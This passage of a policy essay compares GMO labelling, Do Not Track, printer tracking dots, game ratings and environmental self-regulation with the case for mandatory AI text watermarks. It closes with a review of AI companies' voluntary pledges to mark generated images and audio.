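In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration decided to judge foods by their characteristics rather than by how producers developed them, so it did not require labels for GMO content as such. Its 2001 draft guidance allowed companies to state voluntarily that a food contained GMO ingredients. They could also state that a food contained none, if they could prove it and did not suggest that non-GMO food was better.

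*Labeling of genetically modified food closer to reality in the United States* (2013) estimated that 60% to 80% of the processed foods in a typical American grocery shop contained GMO ingredients, and that almost none were labelled as containing them. BioWorld reported that Austin Sullivan, an executive at the cereal maker General Mills, explained why companies avoided such labels at a public discussion in 2002. He said GMO ingredients gave shoppers no benefit that a company could advertise, so a label carried "only downside risk".

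Sellers did declare GMO content when they could offer buyers something in return. According to the agricultural economics magazine Choices (2003), tomato puree with a voluntary GMO label went on sale in Britain in 1996 and was popular because it cost less than ordinary puree. A translator who charges half the usual rate might likewise be happy to say that a model did most of the translation.

Companies that avoided GMO ingredients advertised the fact. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Shoppers already have a choice regarding biotech foods*, an opinion piece against mandates, counts 6,899 new American food and drink products with non-GMO labels between 2000 and 2009. Adalja and colleagues put sales of products with a recognised, independently verified non-GMO label at over $26 billion in 2019.

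Unraveling here starts with the sellers who avoid the disliked process, and their labels make the absence of a label informative. Suppose that 70 of every 100 products contain GMO ingredients and that 24 of the other 30 have a non-GMO label. An unlabelled product then has a 92% chance of containing GMO ingredients. A shopper who knows this can avoid GMO food even though no seller declares it, but one who believes that GMO ingredients are rare will wrongly assume that an unlabelled product is probably free of them.

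### Europe's mandate and the retailers

The European Union made GMO labels compulsory in 1997 and tightened the rules in 2004. Since then, food has needed a label if GMO material makes up more than 0.9% of any ingredient, even when processing has removed every detectable trace.

Most big food companies avoided selling food that would need a GMO label. Greenpeace, which campaigned against GMO crops, reported in *We won't sell it* (2005) that 49 of 60 leading European retailers and producers kept GMO ingredients out of their own brands. The *Choices* article, by the agricultural economists Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère, found labelled products virtually absent from European and Japanese shops. It argued that manufacturers preferred to keep GMO content below the labelling threshold because shoppers took the label as a warning.

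The label was probably only part of the reason. Europeans had just lived through the mad cow crisis, in which officials had told them that people couldn't catch the disease. Environmental groups campaigned against imports of GMO soybeans from 1996, before the first labels. In 1998 the EU stopped approving new GMO crops. A cautious supermarket might have dropped GMO food without any labelling law.

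Retailers may also have overestimated their customers' objections. King's College London's *Do European Consumers Buy GM Foods?* (2008), an EU-funded project, found labelled GMO products on sale in six of the ten countries it covered, mostly soya oil and foods made with it. The researchers compared barcode records of shoppers' purchases with the same shoppers' questionnaire answers. Most shoppers did not avoid the labelled products. About a third were wrong about whether they had bought any, and another third didn't know. The label was often in small print on the back, so their purchases may reflect inattention as much as acceptance.

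### Can a compulsory label reduce choice?

Supporters of GMO labels said that shoppers should be able to choose. Carter and Gruère (2003) objected that shoppers in the EU, Japan and Australia, where labels were compulsory, had no choice, because shops no longer stocked the cheaper GMO food that some would have bought. Carter and Gruère preferred voluntary non-GMO labels, which let people who want to avoid GMOs pay extra while everyone else buys what they like.

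The philosophers Robert Streiffer and Alan Rubel replied that the objection confused choice with autonomy. Roughly, shoppers can act on their own values only if they know how a food was made, and knowing lets them do so even if the shop stocks only one kind. They added that Americans overwhelmingly favoured compulsory labels in surveys, and that narrow economic arguments did not justify Congress in overruling the public.

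Carter and Gruère accepted that autonomy is a reason to prefer compulsory labels to no labels, but not a reason to prefer them to voluntary non-GMO labels. They also distrusted the surveys, since almost anyone will say yes to free information. When Oregon voted on compulsory labels in 2002, 73% of voters rejected them.

An AI mandate could reduce choice in the same way. If publishers refused all marked text, a reader who would accept a machine translation of an obscure manual might get no translation at all. Carter and Gruère's alternative would avoid this, but it requires a reliable way to certify work as free of AI.

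### Vermont's law and the federal standard

Vermont is the only American state that has put a compulsory GMO label into effect. Its law was passed in 2014 and applied from 1 July 2016. It covered food with more than 0.9% GMO content by weight and set fines of $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. To avoid the label, a manufacturer needed sworn statements from its suppliers or independent verification.

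Sullivan predicted in 2002 that compulsory labels would make manufacturers demand non-GMO ingredients from their suppliers, as had happened in Europe. Instead, about three months before the Vermont law took effect, General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars and other companies announced that they would label their GMO products nationwide. Changing the recipes would have been difficult, because GMO varieties made up 85% of American maize and 91% of soybeans by 2013.

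A labelling mandate therefore seems more likely to drive a product off the shelves when sellers can easily do without the disliked process. A magazine that uses AI for a few captions might give it up to avoid a label, but a company that uses AI to translate thousands of manuals a month would probably keep it and accept the label.

Vermont's labelling law had influence outside the state because printing separate packaging for one small state was expensive. AI providers can more easily limit marking to one place, as OpenAI did when it turned on its text watermark by default only in the EU.

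Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, a federal law replaced it. The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard required labels across the country, but the Department of Agriculture (USDA) didn't issue the rules until 2018, and companies had until January 2022 to comply. A company could print a sentence, a symbol or a QR code for shoppers to scan, or invite them to send a text message. The official term was "bioengineered", which many shoppers did not connect with GMOs.

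The rules also exempted food in which tests could no longer detect modified genetic material, such as many cooking oils and fizzy drinks. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that sued over the rules, estimates that such foods account for about 70% of GMO ingredients (Inklebarger, 2026, *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*). The group also points out that USDA's own research had found QR codes would leave many shoppers without the information.

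In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), grocers and campaigners sued USDA over its labelling rules, and sugar beet growers sided with the government. In 2022 a lower court had found the QR-code option unlawful but left it in force, and had upheld the exemption for refined food. The appeals court disagreed about the exemption, holding that failing to detect modified material is "not legally equivalent" to finding that a food contains none, according to the University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*.

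On 3 August 2026 the lower court struck down the exemption, the QR-code option and the text-message option. The ruling takes effect on 1 January 2028, more than eleven years after Congress passed the law. Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026) reports that USDA had asked for another year.

Companies that can't prevent a labelling mandate can still gain a lot from its details. A QR code in place of a printed GMO label, like a calorie count in a brochure, puts the information where few customers will look. If AI rules copied the GMO exemption for undetectable modified material, they would excuse a provider whenever its own watermark was too weak to detect.

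### Opinion in Vermont before and after the labels

Opponents of GMO labels feared that shoppers would take them as a sign of danger. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) tested this with 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country. The Vermont survey, run by phone, asked how strongly people supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, on a scale from 1 to 5. The national survey, run online at the same times, asked how worried people were that GMO food was a health hazard. Higher scores mean more opposition or worry.

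| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labelling | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labelling | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere, so that a constant difference between the two questions would cancel out. On average, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country. Their headline result, a 19% reduction, comes from a version of the model that gives each place its own trend over time. That version estimates a fall of 0.59 points, probably because opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels and the model projects that rise forward. The simpler estimate, converted to a percentage in the same way, is a reduction of about 8%.

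The result also depends heavily on the March 2016 survey, when opposition in Vermont peaked. By March 2017 the scores in both places were almost exactly the same as three years earlier. Opposition may have peaked with the political fight over the law and subsided afterward. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that Vermont had no such campaign, because its legislature passed the law without a public vote, and they found no significant change in how many Vermonters had noticed information about GMOs. But Adalja and colleagues interviewed leaders of a Vermont coalition that ran a series of local campaigns after the law passed.

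The surveys are better evidence that labels didn't increase opposition than that they reduced it. If labels do reassure people, Kolodinsky and Lusk think it may be by giving them a sense of control. In a Purdue University article by Wallheimer, Lusk also suggested that shoppers who see the label on a brand they trust may decide the ingredients must be fine.

### What shoppers bought

Adalja and colleagues studied sales records for breakfast cereal from more than 10,000 American grocery shops between 2012 and 2017. They found that the debate about GMO labels had changed what people bought, but the labels themselves apparently hadn't.

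During this period, manufacturers introduced 55 cereals with a verified non-GMO label. These sold better in states and months where more people searched for GMO topics on Google, and searches rose when a state was considering a labelling law, even if it later failed. The published version of the study, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (2023), attributes 36% of the uptake of new non-GMO products to differences in awareness. The 17 cereals introduced during the legislative debates reached an average market share of 0.65%, which Adalja and colleagues estimate would have been 0.46% without the extra attention.

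The researchers compared Vermont with a "synthetic Vermont", a weighted mix of Maine counties where cereal sales had previously followed the same pattern as Vermont's. After Vermont's lower house passed the bill in 2013, the market share of non-GMO cereals rose by about 1.5 percentage points more in Vermont than in the synthetic one. The researchers found no further change when the law took effect in 2016.

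That second comparison is weaker than it looks because the big cereal companies had put the same labels on boxes in Maine. It could therefore detect only an effect specific to Vermont, where more people knew what the labels meant. Its margin of error also includes a fall of about two percentage points in the market share of GMO cereals. But sales within Vermont didn't noticeably change either. The most likely explanation is that people who wanted to avoid GMO food were already buying cereals with non-GMO labels.

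Earlier surveys and laboratory experiments had suggested a much stronger reaction, with people willing to pay over 40% more on average for non-GMO food. That gap is a reason to doubt that nearly 30% of ChatGPT's users would have used it less if OpenAI had marked its text. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a student who ignores a watermark may fail a course, and shoppers face no such penalty for ignoring a GMO label.

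Some research still finds that GMO labels put people off. Food Ingredients First's *US research examines how GMO labeling affects consumer food purchasing decisions* reports that even a neutral label made shoppers think about the drawbacks of GMOs and become more reluctant to buy. The researchers expected a larger effect from Brazil's label, a yellow triangle that looks like a hazard sign, than from the green American logo.

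### Labels for human work

If AI follows the same path as GMO food, the first sellers to label their work will be those who made it without AI, and some already do. The Not By AI badge appeared in 2023 for websites and other work that people made at least 90% themselves. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Later that year the closing credits of the television series *Pluribus* included a statement that humans had made it.

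Labels certifying that a text was written without AI are much harder to verify than non-GMO labels. A non-GMO certifier can trace grain back to the seed, check that the farm and factory kept it separate, and test it for modified DNA. Refined oil contains no DNA to test, so the certifier has to rely on the paperwork. The text of a finished novel doesn't record how it was written, and there is usually no paperwork to check because the author worked alone.

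A style-based detector could identify a novel generated with a simple prompt, but it couldn't tell whether a chatbot had suggested the plot. The Authors Guild therefore relies on a signed declaration from the author, and can take legal action if someone misuses its trademark. It also allows minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks, much as food rules allow traces of GMO material.

Photographs are easier to certify because the camera can do it when it takes the picture. In October 2023 Leica released the first camera that attached Content Credentials to its photos. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added them to some models, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach them to every picture taken with the built-in camera app. California will require camera makers to offer a similar feature from 2028.

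Even a camera that signs its photos can certify something false. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. A simpler trick is to photograph a screen showing an AI picture, which gives a fake scene a genuine signature. Both tricks take some effort, so signatures are still useful to a newspaper that receives hundreds of photos from strangers.

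Carter and Gruère's alternative works less well for AI text because human authorship is hard to certify. Certifiers know how to prove that food is free of GMO ingredients, and the premium on non-GMO food can cover the expense. An AI provider can easily mark text as the model writes it, but a human author can hardly prove that no model was involved. If society relied only on "human-made" labels, honest writers would have to prove their authorship, and most of them couldn't. This argument for marking AI output is much stronger for text than for photographs.

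### Would a compulsory mark stigmatise AI or normalise it?

In Europe, where labelled food was rare, retailers treated the GMO label as a warning. Sales hardly changed in America when the label appeared in small print on some of the country's most familiar cereals. The two markets differed in other ways too, but people would probably find a mark less alarming if it appeared on most of what they read than if it appeared only on a few suspicious items. A mandate that covers every major provider may therefore harm honest users less than a single company's decision to mark its output.

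Any negative reaction to AI marks could still be strongest in the first months. In the cereal study, public debate drew people towards non-GMO products before any compulsory label existed, and a debate about AI marks could similarly make readers more wary of AI. Most experiments on AI labels can't show whether such a reaction would fade, because they only measure people's responses to labels that are new to them.

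Hidden watermarks may also give readers little chance to get used to AI text. Someone who sees a small "AI-generated" label on a weather report and a bus timetable every day will soon stop noticing it. But readers don't see text watermarks and may hear of them only when a detector finds one in a student's or journalist's work, so they would associate watermarks with cheating.

Some objections to AI would remain even after people got used to it. A shopper who has eaten GMO cereal for years without harm has a reason to stop worrying about it, but however many AI-written essays a teacher sees, they are not evidence that the students can write.

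Where stigma fades, providers lose fewer users by marking their output, so a mandate might become largely unnecessary after a few years. The big cereal brands kept their GMO labels until at least the end of 2017, well over a year after Vermont's law lapsed. But they may simply have known that federal labels were coming and wanted to avoid redesigning their boxes twice.

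## Do Not Track, printer dots and game ratings: three industry agreements compared

General Mills and its rivals labelled GMO food nationwide because Vermont had passed a law. Companies have also accepted unwelcome duties without a law, and some of these agreements have lasted for decades. Three of them resemble AI marking because they required competing firms to do something their customers disliked or wouldn't pay for. Under Do Not Track, websites were to stop tracking visitors across the web, a change advertisers opposed. Makers of colour laser printers were to make every page traceable, a feature no buyer had asked for. Shops were to refuse to sell violent games to teenagers who had the money to buy them. The websites' agreement collapsed, while the printer makers and most of the shops kept to theirs.

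### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a short signal that a browser sent with every request for a web page. It meant that the visitor did not want the site or its advertising partners to follow them from site to site. The browser didn't block anything, so a site could ignore the signal and the visitor would see no difference.

Firefox was the first browser to offer the Do Not Track signal, in early 2011. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Microsoft and Apple followed within months and Google in November 2012. Sending the signal cost browser makers very little, but websites and advertising companies lost money by honouring it, because advertisers pay more when they know who will see an ad. Like readers of AI text, website visitors benefited from a firm's restraint without paying for it.

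*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) used records from an ad exchange to measure how much money was at stake in AdChoices, an opt-out scheme that the American ad industry set up in 2010. Publishers earned 52% less from ads shown to users who had opted out, according to INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers*. People express strong privacy concerns in surveys, but only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out, so opting out cost publishers only about 0.1% of their ad revenue.

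These figures help explain what the advertisers were willing to promise. The Digital Advertising Alliance is a group of trade associations that represented more than 5,000 companies. At a White House event in February 2012, it agreed that its members would honour Do Not Track as long as browsers didn't turn it on by default, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. That May, Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn it on by default.

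Internet Explorer then had 43% of the American market. If all its users had sent the signal, and every site had honoured it at a loss of 52% per user, publishers would have lost about 22% of their ad revenue. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because people update browsers slowly and advertisers might have paid more for the users they could still track. Even so, the default would have made the promise to honour the signal very expensive, when it had been almost free.

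The Association of National Advertisers, whose board included executives from General Mills and Kellogg, sent Microsoft a letter asking it to reverse the decision. ANA (2012) warned that less data would mean less free content, and pointed out that the makers of Apache, the software behind nearly two-thirds of websites, had already designed it to ignore the new browser's signal. The alliance then announced in the *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* that it would not penalise companies for ignoring a default signal.

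The alliance argued that a default reflects the browser maker's wishes rather than the user's. This argument was convenient for advertisers, but it was also the position in the draft technical standard, which Microsoft (2015) cited when it dropped the default. But the argument applies equally to a default of "off", since someone who has never opened the settings hasn't agreed to tracking either.

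Meanwhile, a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, was trying to agree on what a site should do when it received the signal. After nearly two years and eight face-to-face meetings, the group rejected the advertisers' proposal in July 2013. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have limited how long companies could keep a list of the exact pages a person had visited, but would still have let them record the person's presumed interests, such as travel.

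The alliance left the talks that September, complaining that the group had not even defined "tracking". The group's co-chair, Swire (2013), replied that he no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both advertisers and privacy advocates would actively support. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, according to the closing notice, "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the signal from Safari that year, and Mozilla later removed it from Firefox.

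Nobody involved could force a website to comply. The W3C's standards are voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, endorsed Do Not Track, but Congress never gave it the power to punish sites that ignored the signal. The alliance could have disciplined its members, but they were the companies that stood to lose money. A site that complied alone would have lost revenue while its competitors kept theirs. AI providers face the same prisoner's dilemma. The site would also have earned little goodwill, because visitors couldn't see which sites complied.

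Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part in the talks, thought they could have succeeded only if the ad industry had had reason to fear their failure, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

### A similar signal backed by law

Global Privacy Control works much like Do Not Track. The browser sends sites a signal not to sell or share the visitor's data. The main difference is that California requires companies covered by its privacy law to obey the signal.

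Compliance rose but is far from complete. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined about 25,000 popular websites. In November 2022, 2,429 of them had a link for opting out of data sales, and 212 of those, or 9%, honoured the signal. A year later, 2,987 sites had some way to opt out, and 814 of those, or 27%, honoured the signal. Some of the sites that did not honour it may have been too small for the law to cover.

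Phone apps do worse. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2026) found an opt-out setting in only 48 of 100 popular apps, and the signal largely ineffective across 1,811 apps. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* describes an audit in which most popular websites still tracked users who had opted out, though the company that ran it sells its findings to lawyers who sue over such violations.

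The penalties have been small. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring the signal. In February 2026 Disney paid $2.75 million for failing to apply customers' opt-outs to all their devices and services. That was a record under the law, but tiny for a company with annual revenue of more than $90 billion. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, call for effective enforcement, especially against big publishers.

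About a dozen states now give residents the right to opt out with such a signal. Senator Ron Wyden complained in a letter to state attorneys general that some companies honour the signal only for users who seem to be in those states, while others honour it for everyone.

From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer the signal, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The signal will still be off until users turn it on, which is the default that Microsoft and the advertisers disagreed about.

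The contrast between the two signals is good evidence that legal backing matters, because both involve much the same technology and industry. The comparison is imperfect because California's law also specifies what a site must do when it receives the signal, whereas advertisers and privacy advocates never agreed on what Do Not Track required.

### Printer dots

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimetre across, to every page. People can hardly see them without a magnifying glass and blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern used by one series of Xerox printers. It was a grid of 15 by 8 dots, repeated across the page, that encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

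Governments wanted the dots because they feared people would forge banknotes on colour machines. A Xerox researcher told *PC World* in 2004 that the company had developed the method about twenty years earlier to calm those fears. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, said it used the codes only after someone had found a forgery. Documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation later obtained suggested all the major manufacturers had secretly agreed with governments to make their printers traceable.

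Few companies had to agree to print the dots. A 2018 Dresden study of the dots sampled 141 printers from 18 manufacturers, and some brands bought their printing mechanism from a competitor, as HP did from Canon. A newcomer couldn't easily undermine the agreement either, because a colour laser printer is hard to design and build.

The printer makers also risked losing almost no customers, because buyers compared price, speed and print quality and couldn't avoid a feature they had never heard of. As in the model of two AI providers, a company in that position will accept a mark in return for even a small benefit, such as a government's goodwill.

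Users have been able to learn about the dots since 2004, but avoiding them is still difficult. The Electronic Frontier Foundation listed the printers on which it had and hadn't found yellow dots, but warned that a printer without visible dots might use some other code. Most people also have no reason to care, because they print nothing that anyone would want to trace.

The privacy objection is that the dots identify a particular machine, and often its owner. Someone who prints an anonymous leaflet about a local official, or leaks a document to a newspaper, may not know that the paper carries the printer's serial number. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a leaked US intelligence report with the dots still on it, and outsiders read the serial number and the time of printing from them. The FBI had another way to find the leaker, Reality Winner, because workplace records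 showed that only six people had printed the report. In 2008 the European Commission said identifying people through such codes might violate their rights to privacy and data protection.

An AI watermark that only marks text as AI-generated reveals much less than printer dots do. But a watermark with a separate key for each customer would raise the same objection as the dots and be just as easy to introduce quietly. The dots could stay secret because only investigators needed to read them, but once teachers can run a watermark detector, students will soon hear about it.

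### Game ratings

In the early 1990s American game companies had a commercial reason not to limit violence in their games. When the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* came out for home consoles in 1993, Nintendo insisted on a version without blood. Sega's version, which let players unlock the blood with a code, sold better.

That December, senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games. Early in 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the industry set up an acceptable system of its own within about a year. The industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) that year.

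Game publishers then had little choice but to submit their games for rating, because console makers wouldn't license an unrated game and the big retail chains wouldn't stock one. Both also generally refused games rated "Adults Only", so publishers had a strong reason to tone down a game to get a "Mature" rating, for ages 17 and over. In 2005 the board changed *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* from Mature to Adults Only after players found a hidden sex scene, and major retailers took it off their shelves. This penalty was much heavier than any the advertising alliance threatened over Do Not Track.

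However, rating a game is easier than refusing to sell it, and for years shops sold M-rated games to almost any child who asked. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, President Clinton asked the FTC to study how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. The agency sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to try to buy M-rated games.

| Year of test | Children able to buy an M-rated game |
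|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Large chains improved sooner than small shops. In the FTC's 2005 test, national retailers sold the game to 35% of the children, compared with 63% at local and regional shops. A chain can train its cashiers and program its tills, and it has more to lose from bad publicity. The ESRB also worked with retailers on their policies and sent its own mystery shoppers twice a year.

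A powerful retailer doesn't enforce every rating equally well. In 2012 the FTC found that Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children who tried to buy one. Across all shops, 30% of children could buy an R-rated DVD and 47% could buy a music CD with a parental warning. Shops may have enforced game ratings better because politicians had threatened the games industry more than the film and music industries, though the ratings board's work with retailers may explain some of the difference.

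The threat of legislation mostly ended in June 2011, when the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. The FTC's next test, about a year later, still found that only 13% of underage shoppers could buy M-rated games. The threat may therefore have mattered more in getting shops to start refusing these sales than in keeping them doing so. By then refusal had become routine, and shops lost few sales by it, since many of the children they turned away could come back with a parent.

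These tests covered only packaged games sold in shops. Teenagers can download games without going through a cashier, just as people can run AI models at home without going through a provider.

### When a pledge has no penalty

Three cases are too few to show what usually happens when an industry makes a promise without penalties, but the chemical industry provides a larger test. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Americans blamed the whole industry. In 1989 its trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt over 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

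In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report by law. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 to 160 were members in any given year. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

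Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but after the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before, while other companies sped up. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", making it harder for outsiders to tell careless companies from careful ones.

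The study is stronger evidence that the pledge failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. And if the programme led campaigners to put more pressure on non-members, as King and Lenox think possible, it may have reduced pollution outside its membership.

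King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which inspected its members' plants. The institute twice shared its findings with the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The chemical association behind Responsible Care later required outside audits of its members too.

### Agreements made under threat

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled how the threat of a law affects what a company will agree to. Suppose a law would make a company cut pollution by 100 tonnes at a cost of $10 million, and it has a 60% chance of passing if talks fail. The company's expected cost without an agreement is $6 million, so it will accept any agreement that costs less. If an agreement lets it choose its own methods and reduces the cost from $100,000 to $80,000 a tonne, it will agree to cut up to 75 tonnes.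 A regulator who cares only about pollution can expect a cut of 60 tonnes on average if talks fail, so the two can settle on anything between 60 and 75.

If the law has only a 20% chance of passing, the range falls to 20–25 tonnes. An agreement is still possible but achieves much less. The advertisers' promise to honour a signal that almost nobody would send looks like this kind of agreement.

When several companies are involved, each may hope that the others will do the work. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that it need not prevent an agreement. In their example, two firms each emit 10 units of pollution, and the government will tax both unless they cut the total from 20 to 16. If both cut to 8, each earns 96.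 If only one takes part, it must cut to 6 and earns 84, while the other earns 100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with 64.

Each firm would prefer that the other make the whole cut, but would rather make it alone than pay the tax. One firm will therefore probably make the whole cut and the other none. The government still reaches its target, but at a higher total cost than if the firms had shared the cut.

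This wouldn't work nearly as well for AI marks. When one company avoids a tonne of pollution, the full benefit remains whatever its rival does. But if one provider marks its text and another doesn't, users with something to hide can switch to the one that doesn't. A threat aimed at the whole industry would therefore have to take effect when any major provider refused to mark its output, even if most had agreed.

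### What separated the outcomes

Five conditions help explain why some of these agreements held and Do Not Track didn't.

| Condition | Do Not Track | Printer dots | Game ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms need to agree | No, thousands of sites and ad companies | Yes, about 18 or fewer | Yes, a few console makers and large chains |
| Outsiders can check compliance | With difficulty | Yes, once they know about the dots | Yes, by sending in mystery shoppers |
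| Gatekeepers can exclude those who refuse | Not in practice | Probably, if governments restricted sales | Yes, console makers and chains |
| A credible threat of something worse | No | Probably | Yes, a federal ratings commission |
| Customers don't leave | No, advertisers pay much less | Yes, most never knew | Mostly, since parents can still buy |
| **Result** | **Collapsed** | **Lasted** | **Lasted** |

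Game ratings met all five conditions, so we can't tell from that case which were necessary. The evidence is strongest for the threat of a law, because Global Privacy Control kept most of Do Not Track's design, added a legal duty and achieved at least partial compliance. A gatekeeper can sometimes make an agreement unnecessary. Apple and Mozilla eventually programmed their browsers to block many trackers instead of asking websites to stop.

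### How AI watermarks compare

AI text watermarks meet these conditions only in part. A handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, fewer than make printers. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark, whereas a colour laser printer had to come from a manufacturer. An agreement among the leading companies could therefore cover most casual use but miss the people most determined to avoid a mark.

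Anyone can check whether a provider claims to use a watermark, but only approved organisations can run the detectors needed to check whether it works. An independent tester could copy the FTC's method by opening ordinary accounts, generating 1,000 passages, running the provider's detector on them and publishing the share it detected. If the true detection rate were 60%, the measured rate would usually be within three percentage points of it. The tester would also need to run the detector on human writing, because a provider could otherwise raise its score by flagging everything.

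Text has few gatekeepers, because people can paste it into any email or document. App stores could refuse chatbots that don't mark their output, much as console makers refuse unrated games, but users could still reach those chatbots through a browser. Schools and companies that buy AI for their students or staff have some power over providers, but none over the services people use at home.

For years, providers faced little threat of a law requiring them to mark text. The EU's AI Act changed that, but OpenAI decided to apply its watermark by default only in the EU, which suggests that a legal threat in one market may do little to change what providers do in others.

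The hardest condition to judge is whether customers would leave. Only 0.23% of ad impressions came from people who had opted out of tracking, so most people may not bother to avoid a watermark, even if they say in surveys that they dislike it. But advertisers, who had money at stake, fought Do Not Track for years. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday probably wouldn't bother to switch, but a copywriter whose clients refuse AI text has money at stake, as the advertisers did, and so has more reason to leave. A provider's losses would depend on how much of its revenue comes from customers like the copywriter.

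## Voluntary pledges to mark AI images and audio

From 2023, the leading AI companies made several public promises to mark their systems' output. Like Do Not Track, these promises carried no penalties. They covered images, video and audio but not text, so they test voluntary marking only in the media where it would probably lose a provider the fewest customers.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's administration. The fifth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to develop watermarks, provenance data or both for "audio or visual content". The companies also promised tools for checking whether an item came from their systems. Some news reports, including DW's *AI*, described the pledge as covering text, although the official quoted in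 DW's report mentioned only audio and visual content.

The pledge also applied only to models more powerful than any then available. It covered only systems that a company launched after developing its watermark, and it set no deadline for developing one. It exempted content that people could easily distinguish from reality. The companies intended it to last only until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability AI, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), again covered only audio and visual content.

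In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference. They promised only to be "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks "as appropriate" to realistic audio, video and images. The promise expired at the end of 2024 and excluded products intended mainly for businesses. Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* called the commitments mostly symbolic.

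Many of the same companies belong to C2PA, the group behind the Content Credentials standard. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee, and TikTok is an ordinary member. But the standard is voluntary, so membership is weak evidence that a company attaches credentials or displays them.

### What the companies reported

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions. The four questions on marking covered whether the company had a robust mark for audio, had one for images, offered a checking tool, and worked on common standards. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and didn't test any products, so a company could earn a point by stating that it watermarked its images.

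Marking scored highest of the eight commitments, with an average of 92%, while the average company scored 53% overall. But half of the companies, including Anthropic, had no audio or image models and received full marks by default. The eight companies with such models averaged about 84%. Six of them got full marks, Stability AI did not get the point for audio, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, got zero.

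These scores depend heavily on what a company publishes. A company that marked every image but never said so would score zero, while one that described a watermark on its flagship model would get the point even if its other products had none.

The Munich accord is even harder to assess. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, reviewed it in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), using the companies' replies to a US senator, their updates on the accord's website and their answers to the Center's own questions. Only 12 of the 27 signatories answered those questions. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of their commitments in the reports they gave, but "addressed" means only that a company said something about the subject. The accord gave outsiders no way to audit the companies' claims, so the Brennan Center accepted them all without checking.

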